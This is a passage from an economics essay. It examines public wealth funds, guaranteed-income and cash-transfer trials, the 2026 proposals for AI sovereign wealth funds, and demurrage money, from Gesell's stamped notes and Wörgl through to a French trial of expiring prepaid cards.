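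### Alaska and Norway

Alaska's voters set up the Permanent Fund in 1976 to save part of the state's oil income. The fund is worth more than $80 billion, or over $100,000 per resident. Since 1982 it has paid a yearly dividend to almost every resident, and each person gets the same amount. The dividend was $3,284 in 2022, including a one-off energy payment, and $1,000 in 2025. It is small relative to the fund because the state now spends most of the money it withdraws on public services.

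Damon Jones and Ioana Marinescu compared Alaska with a weighted average of similar states in *The Labor Market Impacts of Universal and Permanent Cash Transfers* (2022). They found the dividend had no effect on the proportion of people with jobs, but raised part-time work by 1.8 percentage points. Some people probably worked less, while others found work because Alaskans had more to spend. There were signs of job losses in industries that sell outside the state, but not in ones that serve local customers, which fits this explanation.

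Economists disagree about how quickly Alaskans spend the dividend. Chang-Tai Hsieh's *Do Consumers React to Anticipated Income Changes?* (2003) found no jump in spending when it arrived. Lorenz Kueng's *Excess Sensitivity of High-Income Consumers* (2018), which used more detailed bank and card records, found that people spent 25 cents of each dollar on everyday goods and services within three months, and that high earners spent more than half. Neither study measures the full share of the dividend that Alaskans spend, because they know it is coming and may spend some of it in advance or buy a car with it.

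Norway also saves its oil income, but pays no dividend. Its fund is worth about $2 trillion, or more than $350,000 per resident, and owns around 1.5% of the world's listed shares. The government aims to spend no more than the fund's expected return, about 3% of its value each year. That money pays for between a fifth and a quarter of the national budget. If the government sent it to residents instead, each would receive roughly $11,000 a year. Trammell and Ho point out that using a fund to pay for government spending is closer to providing free public services than to a basic income.

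Few countries can build a fund the way Norway did. Norway taxes oil companies' profits at 78%, and the companies can't take the oil elsewhere. Even so, the fund took almost thirty years to reach its present size, and more than half of its value comes from investment returns rather than oil money.

### What people do with regular payments

Alaska's dividend is too small to show what people would do with a payment they could almost live on. In the largest recent American trial, 1,000 people on low incomes received $1,000 a month for three years, while 2,000 others received $50 a month. Eva Vivalt and colleagues reported in *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income* (2024) that those who received $1,000 were 2 percentage points less likely to have a job and worked about 1.3 hours a week less. If the economy had too little demand, this drop in work would matter less than what recipients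 did with the money.

Their spending rose by only about $310 a month, according to a companion paper on consumption led by Alexander Bartik. That is about a third of the extra $950, far below the 90% that Imas assumes workers spend. The survey probably missed some purchases, and people may have saved because they knew the payments would stop. But the result is still a reason to doubt that dividends would replace wages dollar for dollar. If the true share were as low as half, no change in ownership could keep output at 100 in Imas's example.

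A trial in rural Kenya measured how cash transfers affected the whole local economy. The charity GiveDirectly gave about $1,000 each to more than 10,000 poor households, a total equal to about 15% of local output. *General Equilibrium Effects of Cash Transfers* (2022), by Dennis Egger and colleagues, estimates that each dollar raised local output by about $2.50, while prices rose by only 0.1%. Shops and mills had spare capacity, so they could serve more customers without raising prices much. These villages are very different from an automated economy, but they had the same problem, which is that businesses could produce more but customers lacked the money to buy it.

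A second Kenyan trial is relevant to whether people should be able to sell their stakes. Abhijit Banerjee and colleagues (2023) compared villagers who received about $500 at once with others who received it in monthly payments over two years. Those who received the lump sum started more businesses. A third group, promised payments for twelve years, also did better than the two-year group. People without access to credit seem to gain from receiving capital early, or from an income secure enough to plan around.

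Imas's employers and their rivals have begun to fund this kind of research. Knight (2026) reports in *Basic Income is proposed by several AI leaders* that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, helped to fund the American trial, but said in May 2026 that fixed cash payments alone would not be enough and that people should own part of the gains from AI. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic commits $200 million to research that includes large trials of promising policies.

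### A payment of $10,000 a year

A fund that earns 4% a year after inflation and pays out all of it needs $250,000 for each person who receives $10,000. The United States has about 270 million adults, so the fund would need $67.5 trillion:

$10,000 × 270 million ÷ 0.04 = $67.5 trillion

That is slightly more than all the shares American households own, and more than twice the country's annual output. If the payment had to grow by 2% a year to keep up with the economy, the fund could pay out only half its return, so it would have to be twice as large.

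If the government contributed $300 billion a year to the fund, about 1% of output, and reinvested a 4% return, the fund would take 59 years to reach $67.5 trillion. AI might shorten the wait by raising returns. At a 10% return, a $27 trillion fund would produce the same income, and the same contributions would build it in about 24 years.

A fund that owns part of the whole market is well suited to such uncertainty because its income grows if capital takes more of the economy's income, and stays modest if AI disappoints and people keep their wages. Dynan and Elmendorf (2026), who compare long-term scenarios for the American economy, argue that policies that work across different scenarios are especially valuable. But a small fund can't help people who lose their jobs in the next few years, so governments would still need to make cash payments in the meantime.

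### The proposals of 2026

Senator Bernie Sanders's American AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act, introduced in June 2026, would create a fund without decades of saving by imposing a one-time 50% tax on the largest AI companies, payable in stock. The tax would apply to companies with more than $200 million in receipts from activities such as AI services, data centres and advanced robotics, according to The Trusted Professional, a publication for accountants. A company with 100 million shares could pay by issuing another 100 million to the fund, which would leave existing shareholders with half the company.

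*Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund* (2026), from Sen. Bernie Sanders's office, estimates that a 5% annual dividend would pay everyone in America more than $1,000. The arithmetic is right, since 5% of $7 trillion is $350 billion. But most AI companies pay small dividends or none, so the fund would have to press them to pay more or sell some of its shares. If it sold 5% of its remaining shares each year and prices didn't rise, it would have sold half its stake in about 14 years.

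Selling shares to rich investors would turn some of their savings into other people's spending and so raise demand. If people spent 60 cents of each dollar they received, the payments would add about $210 billion a year to consumption, or 0.7% of output, before subtracting any spending cuts by the shareholders who had lost half their stock.

Sanders's office also makes the misleading claim that if AI companies lost value, the companies would bear the losses, not the government. The government would have paid nothing for the shares, so it would have no outlay to lose, but the public would own half the shares and bear half the loss. If the shares fell by 50%, a $1,000 payment would fall to $500.

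The Trump administration has not settled on a plan. According to Fortune (2026), President Trump has suggested that the government take stakes in AI companies but has not said how large they would be. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick reportedly favours a national fund, while Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent would put the shares into Trump Accounts, the savings accounts for children that Congress created in 2025.

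The government deposits $1,000 in a Trump Account for each American child born from 2025 to 2028, and families and others can add up to $5,000 a year. The money goes into funds that track the American stock market, and the child can't normally withdraw it before 18. At a 7% return, the deposit alone would grow to about $3,400 by then. A family that also added $5,000 every year would have about $173,000. The accounts will therefore widen the gap between rich and poor children unless the government deposits more for poor children. The oldest children who receive the $1,000 won't turn 18 until 2043.

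OpenAI's *Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) proposes a public wealth fund that would invest in companies that develop AI and companies that use it, and could pay its returns directly to citizens. The proposal leaves open who would provide the money, which is the hardest part. The British Labour MP Liam Byrne has also called for a national wealth fund to spread ownership.

Britain tried personal accounts from 2002, when the government began putting at least £250 into a Child Trust Fund for every newborn. A new government stopped the payments in 2011 to save money. Hundreds of thousands of young adults have not claimed their accounts, worth about £2,000 each, many because they don't know the accounts exist. An annual dividend is harder to forget, even in Alaska, where residents have to apply for it each year.

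### Valuation, control and risk

Private AI companies are hard to value, which is a serious problem for a wealth tax paid in cash. A tax paid in shares mostly avoids this problem, because half of the shares will be worth half of the company, whatever its value turns out to be. Companies that also have other businesses would still be difficult to handle. Sanders's bill would require large ones to separate their AI businesses from the rest, and someone would have to decide whether a search engine that answers questions with AI belongs in the AI business, which would be half publicly owned.

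Critics quoted by The Center Square, a news service, expect the bill to drive AI companies abroad and put American ones at a disadvantage. A tax on existing shares is hard to escape by leaving later, so it need not reduce the investment companies have already made. The greater danger is to future investment, because founders who had seen one "one-time" tax of 50% would expect another and might start their next company in another country. In the 1970s, Sweden's trade unions considered a slower method, proposed by the economist Rudolf Meidner, in which companies would issue shares worth 20% of their profits to worker funds every year. The funds would have owned a majority of a company earning 10% on its capital after about 35 years. Business fought the plan, Parliament adopted a much weaker version, and the next centre-right government abolished it.

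Politicians may also misuse a fund that votes its shares. Under Sanders's plan, the president would nominate a seven-member commission from a list provided by Congress, and the commission could use the fund's shares to block companies' decisions. A future president might favour members who would steer data centres to friendly states or punish a company for its chatbot's opinions. Norway limits this risk by buying small stakes in thousands of foreign companies. Some supporters of public funds suggest that the government hold shares without votes, but the public would then lose the extra control that, for Trammell and Ho, distinguishes a fund from a basic income.

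Safety rules create a more direct conflict. A government that owned half of an AI company would lose money whenever its regulators delayed a model, and so would every voter who received a dividend. The US government already has a weaker form of this interest, because it collects 21% of the company's taxable profits. The Norwegian state owns two-thirds of the oil company Equinor and still regulates and taxes it heavily, so separate agencies can manage the conflict. But money has also influenced Norway's decisions. In November 2025 its parliament suspended the ethical rules that can require its sovereign wealth fund to sell shares, pending a review, partly because the government feared the rules could force the fund to sell its stakes in large technology companies.

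A fund that owns only AI companies might also own the wrong ones. Cisco, which made equipment for the internet, was briefly the most valuable company in the world in 2000. It then lost more than four-fifths of its value, and its shares took 25 years to recover, even though the internet succeeded beyond most people's expectations. Competition could likewise pass the gains from AI to the banks, hospitals and shops that use it. A fund could guard against this by gradually exchanging its AI shares, over several years, for a stake in the whole world stock market. It would then gain less if a few AI companies came to dominate the economy, but people who had lost their wages could not safely stake their income on predicting which companies would do so.

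## Would money that loses value keep people spending?

Taxes and public funds move income to people who are more likely to spend it. An older proposal would instead charge everyone for holding on to money. Economists call this charge demurrage, after the fee shipowners collect when a customer keeps a ship waiting in port.

### Gesell's rusting money

Silvio Gesell, a German merchant who had lived through a depression in Argentina, argued for money that loses value in *The Natural Economic Order* (1916; English edition 1958). A farmer has to sell potatoes before they rot, but someone with gold or banknotes can wait without loss. Gesell thought this advantage let holders of money push down the price of goods and demand interest for lending. He also thought the advantage stopped investment too early. As people built more houses and factories, the return on them would fall, and once it reached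 about 1%, savers would rather keep their money at home than lend it. Builders would then lose funding, and sellers would lose customers. This is an early account of the lower bound on interest rates.

Gesell wanted money to lose value with time, as food and metal goods do. Every Wednesday, the holder of a $100 note would have to stick a ten-cent stamp on it to keep it at face value, at a cost of $5.20 a year. People could avoid the cost by spending, lending or depositing the note before Wednesday. A bank that received the note would then have to buy the stamps, so it would look for a borrower and lower its interest rate if necessary.

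Later issuers in Germany and Austria charged 1% a month. Someone who kept 100 units in stamped notes for a year would pay 12 units for stamps and still have notes worth 100. If the issuer instead took 1% of the remaining balance each month, as it could with an electronic account, the 100 units would shrink to 88.64 (100 × 0.99¹²).

### The experiment in Wörgl

In July 1932 the Austrian town of Wörgl had about 4,300 inhabitants, some 350 of them unemployed. Residents owed the town 118,000 schillings in taxes, more than twice what it normally collected in a year. The mayor, Michael Unterguggenberger, was a follower of Gesell and persuaded the council to issue its own notes with a charge of 1% a month. The town printed notes worth 32,000 schillings but needed far fewer, and on average about 5,500 schillings' worth circulated. It backed the notes by depositing ordinary schillings at a local bank.

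The town paid labourers on its public works entirely in the new notes, and its regular staff partly in them. Shops accepted the notes, and the town took them for local taxes. The labourers repaired roads and built a concrete bridge and a ski jump, among other projects. Estimates of the total cost range from about 100,000 to 180,000 schillings. The workforce grew from 20 to 60 men. Admirers of the experiment say that unemployment fell by 25% in Wörgl while it rose by 19% in Austria as a whole. Thomas Wendel later allowed for layoffs that the 25% figure had missed, and put the fall at 11% to 16%.

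The Austrian central bank objected that only it could issue banknotes. The district authority banned the notes in January 1933, but the town appealed and kept using them. It withdrew them that September, after the government threatened to send the police. In November, the country's highest administrative court upheld the ban. Without the notes, the town laid off its relief workers within months.

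Wörgl's experiment is weak evidence for demurrage. Nobody compared the town with a similar one that carried out the same works using ordinary money, and the works would have created jobs whichever money the labourers were paid in. The town also had other funding from about 79,000 schillings of back taxes paid by residents, a 12,000-schilling loan from the province, and unemployment relief funds. The back taxes could have paid for works only once, and would probably have run out in the second year. The bank also lent out the schillings that backed the notes, so the town had more money in circulation as well as money that changed hands faster. The notes came to only 1.3 schillings per resident, while the average Austrian had about 159 schillings in cash and bank deposits.

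Many people didn't want to keep the notes. Jeremy September's *A Sustainable Miracle?* (2026) finds that they exchanged between 34,500 and 66,300 schillings' worth for ordinary money, despite a 2% fee. The full extent of these exchanges will probably never be known, because the daily records no longer exist. A municipal secretary recalled that staff took their pay straight downstairs to the bank. The charge for holding the notes gave people a reason to get rid of them, but not necessarily to buy anything, because they could hold ordinary schillings without a charge.

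### Stamp scrip and regional currencies

In the United States, the economist Irving Fisher proposed a charge 20 times Gesell's rate. The holder of a $1 note would add a two-cent stamp every week. After a year, the stamps would have brought in $1.04, enough for the issuer to exchange the note for a dollar and cover its costs. Senator John Bankhead introduced Fisher's bill for up to $1 billion of these notes in February 1933, but it never came to a vote.

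Most American towns that issued stamp scrip required a stamp each time someone spent a note, instead of each week. That taxed spending and rewarded hoarding, the opposite of what Fisher wanted. *Stamp Scrip* (2008), from the Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland, cites a count of 95 issues, only two of which used dated stamps. Most issues were worth between $300 and $500, and none above $2,000 succeeded.

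In the few towns with records, scrip changed hands about one to four times a week, probably much faster than ordinary dollars. But people with both kinds of money would spend the scrip first and keep the dollars, so scrip could circulate quickly without any rise in total spending.

The same problem makes modern regional currencies hard to assess. The Chiemgauer, which a teacher and his students launched in Bavaria in 2003, is worth one euro and loses value unless its holder pays a regular charge. Businesses also pay a fee to change it into euros, which encourages them to spend it with local suppliers instead. That may help the region's shops, but partly at the expense of shops elsewhere. The WIR, a Swiss currency for trade between businesses, was also based on Gesell's ideas at first, but its operators had formally renounced them by 1952. It survived without them, and by 2009 its yearly turnover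 was about 1.6 billion Swiss francs, according to September.

### Keynes's objection and negative interest rates

Keynes argued in the *General Theory* that the idea behind stamped money was sound, but that Gesell had overlooked how many things can replace banknotes. If notes became costly to hold, people would turn to bank deposits, short-term loans, foreign money, jewellery and gold. The staff in Wörgl who exchanged their pay for schillings did much the same. A charge on cash therefore works only if it also covers close substitutes, especially bank deposits.

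Central banks have tried the reverse, charging for deposits but not for cash. Between 2014 and 2022, the European Central Bank charged commercial banks up to 0.5% a year on money they kept with it. Switzerland's central bank charged up to 0.75%. Commercial banks passed some of the cost on to companies, but rarely to ordinary households, who could have withdrawn their savings in cash.

Studies of negative interest rates have found mixed results. Carlo Altavilla and colleagues, in *Is There a Zero Lower Bound?* (2022), found that companies with a lot of cash at banks that charged for deposits responded by investing more. But Gauti Eggertsson and colleagues, in *Negative Nominal Interest Rates and the Bank Lending Channel* (2024), found that once Swedish banks had cut household deposit rates to zero, further central bank cuts had much less effect on mortgage rates. Slightly negative rates are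 therefore possible, but cuts below zero do less than ordinary cuts, and nobody has tested a rate of −3%.

In *Overcoming the Zero Bound on Nominal Interest Rates with Negative Interest on Currency* (2003), Willem Buiter and Nikolaos Panigirtzoglou propose charging people to hold cash as well. In the earlier example, the shift in income lowered the natural rate to −3%, so with inflation at 2%, the central bank would have to set its rate at −1%. If cash also lost 1% a year, nobody would gain by withdrawing their money from the bank to hold it as cash. In their models, an economy can avoid or escape the lower bound if cash never earns more than other assets.

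The charge is hard to collect in practice because an unmarked banknote doesn't show how long anyone has held it. One alternative, which goes back to the economist Robert Eisler, is to treat cash and money in accounts as two currencies and let cash gradually lose value against account money. Miles Kimball's *Negative Interest Rate Policy as Conventional Monetary Policy* builds on this work and argues that central banks should routinely control the interest rate on paper money. Buiter (2005), in *Overcoming the Zero Bound on Nominal Interest Rates*, prefers Gesell's charge to Eisler's plan because nobody knows which of the two currencies people would use to set wages and prices. If they kept using cash, the lower bound on interest rates would still apply.

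Higher inflation would have a similar effect without any stamps. With a central bank rate of zero, raising expected inflation from 2% to 3% would lower the real rate from −2% to −3%. But a central bank that can't cut rates any further may struggle to raise inflation, and higher prices would hurt workers whose pay didn't keep up.

### A trial with expiring cards

The best evidence on how people use money that loses value comes from a randomised trial in France. Boehm, Fize and Jaravel (*Five Facts about MPCs*, 2025) worked with a bank that sent 915 customers prepaid cards worth €300 in spring 2022. Recipients could use the cards in shops or online but could not withdraw cash.

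| Card | Recipients | What happened to unspent money | Extra spending in about a month |
|---|---:|---|---:|
| Ordinary | 379 | The bank returned it after five months | €69 (23%) |
| Losing value | 268 | It fell by roughly 10% of the balance each week | €105 (35%) |
| Expiring | 268 | The recipient lost it after three weeks | €183 (61%) |

The researchers compared each household's total spending, on the card and from its usual accounts, with that of about 85,000 households without a card. If someone bought groceries with the card and saved the same amount from their salary, the groceries did not count as extra spending.

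Most recipients could easily have met the deadline by using the card for their normal shopping and saving €300 of their own money, since the average household in the sample already spent about €418 a week. Yet the deadline nearly tripled the extra spending. Boehm and colleagues suggest that it drew people's attention to spending and away from other considerations. A letter urging half the recipients to spend quickly on French products made no significant difference, so recipients probably weren't just trying to please the researchers. The extra spending came in the first three weeks or so, and the researchers saw no clear drop afterwards.

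The result supports expiry dates more than it supports Gesell's proposal. The card that lost value had a weekly charge about 100 times his, yet it raised spending by only 12 percentage points more than the ordinary card. With 268 people in the group, that difference is less certain than the 38 points for the expiring card. A charge of 5% a year might barely affect shopping. The trial did not test a charge on people's main bank accounts. People who received such a card every month might also learn to use it for groceries and save more of their pay.

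For a one-off payment in a slump, though, an expiry date looks useful. If Americans reacted as the French did, a $1,000 payment on an expiring card would add about $610 to spending in the first month, compared with about $230 on an ordinary card. Hong Kong and Northern Ireland used prepaid cards or time-limited vouchers to support spending in 2021. A public wealth fund could pay an emergency dividend in the same way.

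### Owners who hold little cash

The owners whose saving could leave demand too low keep most of their wealth in shares and property. Suppose Gesell's charge of 5.2% a year applied to bank accounts as well as cash. An owner with $20 million, including $200,000 in the bank, would pay $10,400, or 0.05% of their wealth. A worker with $10,000, half of it in the bank, would pay $260, or 2.6%. As a share of wealth, the charge would be 50 times higher for the worker, who also needs the money at hand for rent and food.

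The owner could avoid even the $10,400 by buying shares. The seller would then have the $200,000 and the same reason to get rid of it. As people passed the money on, the prices of shares and property would rise. Total spending would increase only if firms responded by investing more or if owners consumed part of their gains. The richest owners consume very little of theirs. An ordinary interest rate cut has similar effects, and the people who already own the assets gain first.

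Gesell expected that savers who could no longer profit by holding money would keep funding houses and factories until there were so many that capital earned no interest. But that requires machines to become less profitable as their number grows, which Trammell and Patel doubt would happen in a fully automated economy. If they are right, demurrage would encourage owners to accumulate capital without reducing their share of income. A charge that also covered shares, land and private companies would fall on these owners, but it would be a wealth tax, with the problems of valuing assets and stopping them from moving abroad.

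Demurrage, a charge on holding money, would be most useful if most people still worked for wages but owners wanted to save more than firms would invest, even with interest rates at the lower bound. In one version of Fornaro and Wolf's model, automation eventually pushes the natural rate below zero, and demurrage would let the central bank cut its rate to match. Workers could benefit a great deal, because in the model they earn much more at full employment than in the slump.

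A charge on holding money would do much less for people whose work nobody needs. If the island's owners had to pay for holding coins, they might order palaces, but machines would build them. The charge also wouldn't raise much money to share out. Americans and foreigners hold about $2.4 trillion in dollar notes. Even if none of them cut their holdings, a 5.2% annual charge would raise about $125 billion a year, or roughly $460 for each American adult.
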